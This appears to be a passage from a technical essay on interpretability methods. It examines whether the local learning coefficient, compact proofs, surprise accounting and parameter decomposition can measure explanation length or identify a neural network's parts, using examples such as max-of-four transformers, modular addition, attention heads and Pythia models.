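An explanation can also support a claim about a network without allowing anyone to rebuild the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks gave the right answer on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

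The networks use a simple method to pick the largest number. A transformer's attention determines how strongly each token influences the output, and in these networks larger numbers get much more attention. Raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The attention head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest one. Someone who knows only that the network returns the largest number can predict nearly all its answers.

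Proving this takes more work. Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a general argument that, for any weights, the result of the calculation never exceeds the true accuracy. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues use the number of arithmetic operations as the length of the proof. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
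|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the simple pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The second proof relies on the fact that if a network with this architecture is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. The third proof treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assumes the worst case within the group, instead of checking each combination of three numbers. This takes fewer operations but weakens the guarantee.

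The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the behaviour fully if the proof's structural assumptions were correct. For the first proof, that means 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. This column does not measure the shortest description, although it looks more like a learning coefficient than the other columns do. The network has only 8,320 weights, so its coefficient cannot exceed 4,160. The second proof leaves about 16,000 dimensions unexplained because it treats tables of interactions between numbers as free, although the weights restrict which tables are possible.

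Proof length measures the work of checking a claim, which λ does not measure. The claim "returns the largest number" takes a few hundred bits to write, but confirming it by brute force takes 140 trillion operations. Proof length does not measure how many bits it takes to specify the network, because the program that checks the proof already has the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier, a program that receives both the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance.

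Small random errors also affect the two measures differently, because noise that barely changes the loss may need no description but still make a proof much longer. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In the interview, Gross compares this problem to showing that a set of random vectors is nearly orthogonal. In high dimensions they almost always are, but checking 1,000 of them means comparing 499,500 pairs.

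At a fixed length, the guarantee also depends on how cleverly the prover uses the explanation. Some quantities in the third proof depend on a shared number, and a crude proof takes the worst value for each quantity separately, even if no single input could produce those values together. Leaving out a correction for this lowers the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same number of operations.

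Still, proofs can help to evaluate explanations. Running the network on half the inputs can prove an accuracy of about 50% without any insight, and Gross uses this trade-off between proof length and guaranteed accuracy as the baseline that understanding should beat. Proofs that approximate the attention pattern by its single strongest component tended to give better guarantees for networks whose pattern really had that form. A proof's length counts only the time needed to check it, so a compact proof, like a short codeword, may take years to find.

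### Counting coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must rule out every unlikely interaction between parts of a network, and proving the absence of structure is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer at once. ARC therefore wants to explain networks by assuming a lack of structure, and revising the estimate when someone points out a pattern.

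ARC evaluates such explanations by adding the surprise of the explanation itself, which counts the coincidences it relies on, to the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation. Both are measured in bits. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves have the same shape and are joined by a final gate, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

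| Patterns noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Each row keeps the patterns from the rows above it. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each TRUE adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the output comes from an OR gate reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per case. The last row adds that one half of the circuit is exactly the negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so the surprise falls to zero.

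In surprise accounting, the 23 bits measure the reasons the output is always TRUE, rather than the length of a description of the behaviour or the circuit. The behaviour can be described in two words, "always TRUE", and a behavioural code length counts only the bits needed to reproduce it. Describing the circuit would take more, because ARC built its first half by randomly choosing seven gates and whether to put a NOT in each of 14 places. The explanation leaves out these 21 choices because they make no difference to why the output is always TRUE.

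The low-loss volume can set a lower limit in this kind of accounting. Suppose an explanation lists conditions on a circuit, and we draw circuits at random. The probability that the conditions hold, multiplied by the probability of the behaviour given the conditions, is the probability of both. This cannot exceed the probability of the behaviour alone. So if we use exact probabilities throughout, the total surprise is at least the surprise of finding the behaviour in a random circuit.

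The same holds for a network with random weights. If we draw the weights uniformly from the permitted range W, the probability of an excess loss of at most ε is V(ε)/Vol(W), where V(ε) now covers all low-loss settings in W. An explanation made up of conditions on the weights then has a total surprise of at least

log₂ [Vol(W)/V(ε)],

which grows as λ log₂(1/ε), with the global coefficient. For this restricted kind of explanation, the conclusion of the four-step argument is correct. The sentence "it sorts the list" is exempt because it describes the outputs and places no conditions on the weights.

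ARC, however, uses estimated probabilities rather than exact ones. A random circuit satisfies the 23 conditions with probability 2⁻²³, so at least that fraction of circuits always output TRUE. The exact surprise is therefore at most 23 bits even without an explanation. The 256 bits in the first row come from a rough initial guess, and noticing patterns improves that guess. The volume limits how far an explanation can legitimately reduce the total, although an overconfident estimate could still give a total below that limit.

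ARC similarly suggests that if the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, so the search can stop. Uniformly random weights may be the wrong comparison for trained networks, because training makes some patterns likely that would be very surprising in random weights. ARC expects to have to fit explanations alongside training to account for this.

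### Addition modulo 53

Modular addition is a good test case because researchers understand how networks do it. The sum of a and b modulo 53 is the remainder when a + b is divided by 53. In the networks of Cullen and colleagues, each hidden unit adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the sum. The network then scores each possible answer c.

Suppose the weights follow cosine waves. Squaring the sum produces a product of two cosines, and the identity cos x · cos y = ½cos(x + y) + ½cos(x − y) turns this into a wave in a + b. If several units use shifted copies of the same wave, their unwanted terms cancel, leaving

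cos(2πk(a + b − c)/53)

as the score for c, where the whole number k sets the frequency. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. Adding the scores for k = 1 to 26 gives 26 for the correct answer and −½ for each of the others. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a circuit based on such waves in a small transformer.

A network of the type Cullen and colleagues study has 40,704 weights when it has 256 hidden units. Their formula for a typical exact solution gives λ = 20,224. The table compares four descriptions of such a network, assuming that its outputs are exactly right and its weights are perfect waves. The first two rows leave out the constant term.

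| Description | Bits at ε = 0.001 | Further bits to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by λ log₂(1/ε) | 202,000 | 20,224 |
| The wave in each unit | 6,300 | at most 512 |
| A table of all 2,809 answers | 16,090 | 0 |
| The Python function `lambda a,b:(a+b)%53` | 152 | 0 |

For the second row, the reader needs each unit's frequency, plus two shifts and two relative sizes for each unit. These 1,024 shifts and sizes add at most half a bit each when the tolerance halves. The explanation is in effect a smaller model, and its own learning coefficient determines how its length grows as the tolerance shrinks.

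Even a table of answers is much shorter than λ log₂(1/ε), although it involves no insight into addition. The formula might overstate the coefficient here, since Cullen and colleagues warn that special relations between units can lower it, and units that compute perfect waves are a very special case. But even if the coefficient were a tenth as large, the table would be shorter at every tolerance below about 0.004. So λ log₂(1/ε) is not the minimum length of an explanation for this network.

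Unlike the weights in this example, a trained network's weights follow waves only approximately, so the wave description works only while the tolerance is larger than the error from ignoring the deviations. At a finer tolerance, the description must also include the deviations, and the number of bits per halving can rise toward 20,224. Similarly, the table and the Python function fail once the tolerance is smaller than the difference between the network's scores and the exact answers.

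Estimates of the coefficient partly match what researchers know about these networks. In experiments from 2023, the estimates were about 8p for networks that learned to add modulo p, and grew roughly as p² for networks that had to memorise a random table. The length of a lookup table for random answers grows slightly faster than p², so the estimates do distinguish a rule from a list. But doubling p doubles the estimate for a network that adds, while the explanation gets only about one bit longer, to state the larger p.

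The two sets of experiments disagree about how network size affects the estimates. In the 2023 experiments, the estimates were only slightly higher in larger networks, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that they rose in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though all the networks eventually generalised. Different sampler settings might contribute to this disagreement. When Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler on a single trained network, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude.

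Their formulas for memorisation and generalisation also can't be compared directly, because the memorisation formula treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only the outgoing ones. It gives a λ between about 2,800 and 6,800 for a memorising network with 256 units, compared with 20,224 for a network that generalises. These values describe different models, so they don't contradict the thesis that generalising solutions have lower coefficients. In their experiments, with all weights free, the estimate peaked early in training and then fell as test accuracy improved, which supports the thesis.

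The best explanation can also change while the networks stay the same. Researchers had taken differences between networks' units as evidence that the networks use different algorithms for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that they all use one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If that is right, a single template can replace several explanations without any change in the networks' coefficients.

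### What a gap can mean

A gap between the length of an explanation and λ log₂(1/ε) can still be a reason to investigate. Suppose an explanation takes 6,000 bits and λ log₂(1/ε) is 200,000. The difference might come from redundancy, as in the network with 256 units, where the weights have to be precise in thousands of directions to implement a one-line rule. The explanation might also omit something, or describe structure that the architecture can't express concisely. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

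One can check an explanation for omissions by building a predictor from it alone and comparing the predictor's outputs with the network's at finer and finer tolerances. Any large error must then come from something missing or wrong in the explanation. The comparison should include unusual inputs, because an explanation can match the network closely on average and still fail completely on a rare kind of input.

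If the predictor passes, training narrower networks on the same task can help identify redundancy. If the narrower ones behave the same way but have a much lower coefficient, at least part of the gap came from the size of the original network. Newly found structure should also help explain networks that weren't used to find it, as the shared algorithm for modular addition is supposed to do.

An explanation can also be longer than λ log₂(1/ε). It may include reasons or details of the mechanism that a behavioural description does not need, or it may be inefficient. The comparison could also be wrong. If the estimate of λ is as low as the one for the largest Pythia model, almost any serious explanation will look too long.

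A description can take few bits and still be hard to understand. For example, a 256-bit seed can determine a million weights, but a reader learns nothing from the seed about what those weights do.

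## Can it show where to divide a network into parts?

Nobody can study a network with a billion weights all at once, so people who reverse-engineer networks look for parts they can study separately. The learning coefficient looks useful for this because, if two parts are independent, the number of bits needed to describe both should be the sum of the bits needed to describe each.

### When coefficients add up

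Suppose the weights fall into two groups, u and v, and the excess loss is a sum K₁(u) + K₂(v). The average of e^(−nK) used to compute the free energy is then the product of an average over u and an average over v. Apart from logarithmic corrections, these two averages shrink as n^(−λ₁) and n^(−λ₂), so their product shrinks as n^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)) and the whole network has coefficient λ₁ + λ₂. A network made of 100 independent parts with a coefficient of 5 each has λ = 500.

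To check a proposed division, one can calculate a refined LLC for each part, with all the other weights frozen at their trained values, and compare the sum with the LLC of the whole network. The table makes this comparison for losses with two weights, each with a trained value of zero.

| K | u alone | v alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
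| u²v² | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| (v + u²)² | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | ½ |

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives all of these losses except u² + v² as counterexamples. In (u + v)², both weights push the same output up or down, as two attention heads might if they both copied the same word. The data determine only u + v, but each weight looks fully constrained when we test it with the other frozen. The sum is therefore too large when parts share work.

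The loss u²v² makes the sum too small. Ji and colleagues derive it from a network whose output is a + b − ab, with a = b = 1 after training. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If u and v are the deviations of a and b from 1, the squared error is exactly u²v². Each weight backs up the other, so each looks useless when tested alone. The same loss arises if one weight gates the other, as when the output is u·v·x and the target is zero.

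In general, the number of independent constraints on the network's outputs adds up. Ji and colleagues show that if an account of the network lists R quantities that the loss fixes, and small changes to the weights can alter each of them independently, then λ = R/2, no matter how many weights contribute to each quantity.

The coefficients of the parts can also add up to the whole when the parts are not independent. The loss u² + uv + v² has a coefficient of 1, and each weight alone has ½, but the mixed term makes the best value of u depend on v. Even u² + v² doesn't single out u and v as the parts, because it also equals ½(u + v)² + ½(u − v)². In a regular model, suitable coordinates always turn the loss near its minimum into a sum of d squares, and any rotation of those coordinates gives another such sum. Smooth changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, so its value gives no reason to choose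 one set of parts over another.

So someone has to propose the parts first. Checking every possible division is infeasible, since even 144 components can be split into two groups in about 10⁴³ ways.

### Adding up estimates

When we compare estimates instead of exact coefficients, the result also depends on the sampler's settings. Ji and colleagues prove that for a quadratic loss with the usual tether, the joint estimate is never larger than the sum of the separate ones. The gap depends on the ratio of nβ to γ, even with perfect sampling. For (u + v)², the joint estimate is 2% below the sum when this ratio is 0.01, 40% below at 1, and 50% below at 100. At low ratios, the joint estimate is close to the sum because both mostly add up the curvature along each weight, whether or not the weights work together.

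They made this comparison in Pythia-1B, which has one billion weights. For the eight attention heads in its first layer, the joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum. Removing all eight heads at once did far more damage than we would expect from removing them one at a time. Both results are consistent with heads that share work. In the (u + v)² example, removing a contribution of size s from one weight raises the loss by s², but removing it from both raises the loss by 4s². We can't infer how much the heads share from the 5.8%, because it could come from a few directions they have in common or from weak coupling along many, and it would change with the temperature.

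### Watching attention heads separate

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced refined LLCs and applied them to a transformer with about three million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. They estimated the coefficient of one head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. They assessed how much a head matters for a certain kind of text by measuring the loss on that text alone.

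Changing the text can leave the coefficient undefined. A network trained on mixed text, for example, is unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss for computer code. Using the network's own outputs as the target avoids this problem, but Wang and colleagues measured the ordinary loss. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of any estimate, and rely instead on the order of the estimates, which they have some reason to trust.

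They followed the estimates for all 16 heads during training and grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched what the heads do:

- Previous-token and current-token heads attend mainly to the previous or the current token.
- Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it then.
- Multigram heads help to predict common combinations of three or four tokens, which need not be adjacent.

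In the second layer, the heads with low final estimates tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with higher estimates had memorised more multigrams. This agrees with the idea that a rule has a shorter description than a list. However, there are only 16 heads, and "multigram head" was the label for every head that fitted none of the other types, which makes the match between curves and types less impressive. Wang and colleagues say they needed the whole curves, not just the final estimates, to group the heads confidently.

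Two induction heads had almost identical ordinary estimates at the end of training, but one had a much higher estimate when the loss was measured on code. Removing that head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, while the other head mattered more for ordinary repeated phrases.

They also used the refined LLC to find a group of heads that work together. They had a one-layer transformer generate predictions that contain only simple multigrams, then measured each head's coefficient on these predictions and on the normal training text. The two sets of curves were similar early on but diverged partway through training. For some multigram heads in the first layer, the coefficient had an especially large relative drop on the simple patterns. This was surprising because removing those heads damaged multigram prediction throughout training.

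Wang and colleagues guessed that the first-layer heads had stopped predicting simple multigrams and had begun to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer. They tested this on one second-layer head that matches brackets. When they blocked what the first-layer heads sent to it, predictions of nested brackets got worse. This effect appeared at about when the curves had suggested a change of role. For brackets that were not nested, blocking had little effect by the end of training. Measurements of how strongly the second-layer heads read from the first-layer heads also rose at about the same time as the effect on nested brackets appeared.

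Here the researchers used the coefficient to decide where to look, and interventions then confirmed the connection. But they had chosen to divide the network into attention heads, which are units of the architecture, before measuring anything. A mechanism spread across parts of two heads would not have shown up as a separate curve.

### A known circuit in a larger model

Ji and colleagues wanted to compare the geometry of the loss with a mechanism they had identified by other means. They studied how Pythia-1B completes sequences of nested brackets, which it does only moderately well. By removing and replacing the outputs of its 144 attention heads and MLPs (the layers that process each token position separately), they found 26 components that carry out the task in five stages.

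At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as the damage caused by removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

During training, the agreement was weakest for components inside the circuit, where it would have been most useful. One version of the estimate essentially counts the directions in which the loss is steep enough to matter. Changes in this count had a median correlation with changes in causal effect of 0.47 for components outside the circuit and 0.09 for those inside it. According to Ji and colleagues, a circuit component becomes more important because its existing directions matter more, so the number of constrained directions hardly changes. For example, if a model's output is s·θ and θ = 1 after training,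 the coefficient is ½ for every nonzero s, but setting θ to zero changes the output by s, which could be very small or very large.

The total curvature of a component did better, with a median correlation of 0.51 between changes in curvature and changes in the component's causal effect. Much of this correlation came from trends shared by the entire model, since pairing each component's curvature with the typical causal effect across all components gave almost the same result, 0.50. A researcher who didn't already know the circuit could hardly have picked out its 26 members from these curves.

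### Removing the freedom in the weights

Another approach starts by removing the directions in which weights can move freely from the description. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that these directions obscure the network's structure, because they make many of its weights and activations arbitrary. A description without this arbitrariness should be easier to divide into parts.

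They found the usual coefficient unsuitable for this purpose and changed it in two ways. They measure the loss relative to the network's own outputs, and they keep the tolerance at a finite value instead of letting it go to zero. The coefficient at tolerance ε is then the local slope

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε.

The paper's example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. For c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. At much larger tolerances, the w⁴ term dominates and the slope is ¼. At much smaller ones, the slope is ½. (The paper places the change near c^¼, or about 0.56, but setting the two terms equal puts it near c⁴.) A researcher who regards a loss of 0.001 as noise would therefore want a value closer to ¼, but the usual definition gives ½.

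Bushnaq and colleagues call twice this slope the effective parameter count. They conjecture that a description of the network without arbitrary choices would need exactly that many parameters. For w⁴ the count is one half, so the conjecture can't be literally true for every loss, though it may be a reasonable approximation for a network with many weights. They leave the choice of ε open but suggest, for instance, using the amount by which networks trained with different random seeds differ.

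They also describe three structures that produce free directions. Activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, like the two inputs in the earlier linear model that were always equal. The effects of a layer's units on the output may also be linearly dependent. Finally, several ReLU units may switch on for exactly the same data. Two such units act together as a linear map whenever they are on, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. This gives four free directions, compared with two for units that can only be rescaled separately.

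None of this shows where one part of a network ends and another begins. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a way to search for modules, based on a heuristic argument that modular networks are more degenerate. One reason for the link is that interactions between parts take away freedom that the parts have individually. In the loss u²v², for example, if the two weights belonged to separate modules, they could both move freely and the learning coefficient would be 0 instead of ½.

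There is some experimental support for this. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that the estimated LLC of a small transformer fell as it learned more structured solutions, including some with specialised attention heads. A falling estimate shows that something became more degenerate, but one would have to look at the heads to know whether specialisation was the cause.

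The practical method from this programme is the interaction basis, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates that leave out directions with no effect on later computation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) develops a version that also makes each coordinate affect as few coordinates in the next layer as possible. It isolated the relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and on CIFAR-10 images, and its interaction graphs helped to interpret them. It worked poorly on two language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small. The interactions were sometimes sparser than with principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing coordinates, but they were still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

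The link between modularity and degeneracy could still hold despite this failure, because the method uses only some kinds of free direction and can only choose new coordinates for the activations. But nobody has shown that removing this freedom reveals the parts of a language model.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Several of the same researchers then switched from looking for parts in the activations to splitting the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all the network's weights as one vector and writes it as a sum of vectors with the same number of entries, called parameter components. A component can include weights from many layers and heads. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, the corresponding component should be necessary on inputs where the network uses that fact and removable on all others.

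Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) aims for a short description of the components that the network uses on each input. Nobody can minimise the length of this description directly, so APD trains the components with three losses. The first trains the components to add up to the original weights. The second takes the few components that seem most important for an input and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own. The third favours components made of low-rank matrices.

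Rank is a reasonable stand-in for length. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size is the product of a column and a row, so it has only 3,839 free numbers. Because rank takes only whole-number values, APD penalises a smoother quantity, the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to a power below 1.

None of the three losses includes the local learning coefficient. The formula for the third uses the symbol λ, but for singular values. Braun and colleagues say that research on degeneracy inspired their work, and they compare their approach with the refined LLC. A component's rank and coefficient can also differ. A rank-one component that acts only on inputs that never occur still has thousands of free numbers, but its coefficient is zero.

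APD recovered the known parts of three toy models with only a small error. The first model squeezes many rarely active features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and APD found one component for each feature. The second computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and APD found a component for each function. The third is a version of the second with the functions spread over several layers, and APD again found a component for each function. Dividing these models into individual neurons or layers would have given the wrong parts.

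APD required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. Instead of selecting a fixed number of components, SPD trains a second network to learn which pieces are necessary, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. The paper also describes local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients of individual examples. This method uses the slopes of the loss landscape rather than its volumes.

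### From toy models to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 of these subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 were necessary at each position in a text.

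If every choice of 205 subcomponents out of 10,000 were equally likely, listing the ones needed at each position would take about 1,400 bits. A new list is needed for every token, whereas λ log₂(1/ε) is the number of bits needed to describe the weights once to a given tolerance. A decomposition that shortens one of these descriptions need not shorten the other.

During training, the new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses an adversary to find the combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose full or partial removal does the most damage. Removing all of them together would be too easy a test, because a decomposition could pass it by inventing a separate component for each input that reproduces the right output. That would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works.

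Testing combinations also detects both kinds of sharing for which the sum of coefficients fails. If two components cancel each other, as along the valley of (u + v)², removing both does no harm, but removing only one does. If they back each other up, as in the network with output a + b − ab, removing either one does no harm, but removing both does. In both cases, a decomposition that marked the two components as unnecessary would fail the adversary's test.

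The test is only partly successful. The original model's loss is 2.71 nats per token. With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model performed about that well after 8 to 12% of its training. When the adversary took 20 steps to find harmful combinations, the outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.83 nats. After 160 steps they diverged by 25 nats, while a uniform guess would diverge by at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can exploit tiny interference in circuits that are effectively idle, but they expect that much more robustness is possible.

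Other evidence suggests that the subcomponents are useful. Many are active on recognisable kinds of text, and the researchers changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single subcomponent. They also found that subcomponents of the attention layers typically span several heads. If this is common, the heads whose coefficients Wang and colleagues tracked may be the wrong parts to divide the network into, even when the coefficients' curves look orderly.

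Like APD, VPD trains without a learning coefficient. Its loss has five terms, which measure how well the network survives random and adversarial removal of subcomponents, how many subcomponents are necessary, how often each is needed, and how much of the weights the decomposition leaves out. The researchers judge the result mainly by its robustness and the number of active subcomponents. The learning coefficient helped inspire this way of dividing a network, but they don't use it to choose or check the parts.

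Bushnaq and colleagues say that they lack a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Using a refined LLC for this would raise three problems. First, an estimate with 200 sampling steps for each of 10,000 subcomponents would take two million steps, and the decomposition would need new estimates every time the subcomponents changed. Second, adding the estimates would count shared constraints twice. Third, a component can have a low coefficient even if it does something complicated, as long as it stores it robustly, like the program in the signs of 1,000 weights.

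### How parts respond to different data

A single coefficient can't distinguish two parts that are equally constrained by different kinds of data, but the way each part responds to a change in the data can. Suppose half the data are of type A, with a loss of u², and half are of type B, with a loss of v². The weights u and v both have a coefficient of ½. Adding more type A data constrains u more tightly and lets v move more freely, while adding type B data does the reverse.

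Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced such responses in *Structural Inference* (2025) and called them susceptibilities. A component's susceptibility to a token is the rate at which the component's average rise in loss during sampling changes as that token gets more weight in the data. Measuring it doesn't require retraining the network. The samples used to estimate the LLC also give the covariance between the component's loss and the loss on each token, and the susceptibility is minus that covariance. For 16 heads and a million tokens, the result is a table of 16 million numbers instead of 16 coefficients.

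Baker and colleagues used the main patterns in this table to separate known groups of attention heads in the transformer with three million weights. They say the main limitation is the quality of the sampling, so susceptibilities share the estimator's weaknesses. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Andrew Gordon and colleagues used susceptibilities to group tokens that affect the smallest Pythia model in similar ways, and found 510 interpretable clusters. About half of them matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many rarely active directions. This agreement is useful because the two methods are very different. But the clusters divide up the data rather than the network, so someone still has to decide which groups of weights to measure.

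### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this procedure in reverse. A matrix χ of susceptibilities predicts how a small change in the data, dh, alters a list of measurements, dμ, by the equation dμ = χ·dh. They choose a desired dμ and solve for the smallest dh that should produce it.

They first applied this to induction heads in the same small transformer. One of the main patterns in its susceptibilities links repeated phrases in the text to the heads that handle them. They trained new models with the relevant tokens at zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, four models per setting. At zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At four times, they formed sooner, and models often had three of them instead of one or two.

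In the experiment that uses the learning coefficient, a network has to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are wrongly nested. Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly. Equal-Count only compares the two numbers, while Nested also checks the order. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned.

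According to the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner favors the solution with the lower coefficient when two solutions have the same loss. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and found two useful kinds. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, and should make Nested more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have slightly unequal counts, with closing parentheses outnumbering opening ones for more of their length, and should make Equal-Count more complex. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them gives no evidence about which rule is right.

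They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Effect on the estimated LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | falls for both, more for Nested | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means that the networks learned Nested, and an accuracy near 0 means that they learned Equal-Count. Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, and with the "almost nested" sequences all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The other change was meant to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count but lowered it instead, and it had the intended effect only because it lowered the coefficient of Nested more. The researchers suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a theory of small changes to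 apply.

The coefficient may not have caused these striking results. A network can reject an "almost nested" sequence just by counting, so adding more of these gives it extra practice at counting. In "almost equal" sequences, closing parentheses often outnumber opening ones at some point, which is what Nested has to detect. Ordinary training might respond directly to this practice.

The original data also give reason for doubt, because ordinary training produced a mixture of the two solutions. If their coefficients differed by 1, a Bayesian learner with 100,000 examples would prefer the simpler solution by roughly 100,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors. So either the difference is very small or training doesn't follow the Bayesian preference closely. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the correspondence between training and Bayesian learning is a hypothesis.

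Even if the coefficient does explain the outcome, the choice was between two complete algorithms that the researchers already knew. They had trained examples of both before they calculated which data to add. Nobody has such a list of alternatives for a language model, and λ does not provide a way to find them.
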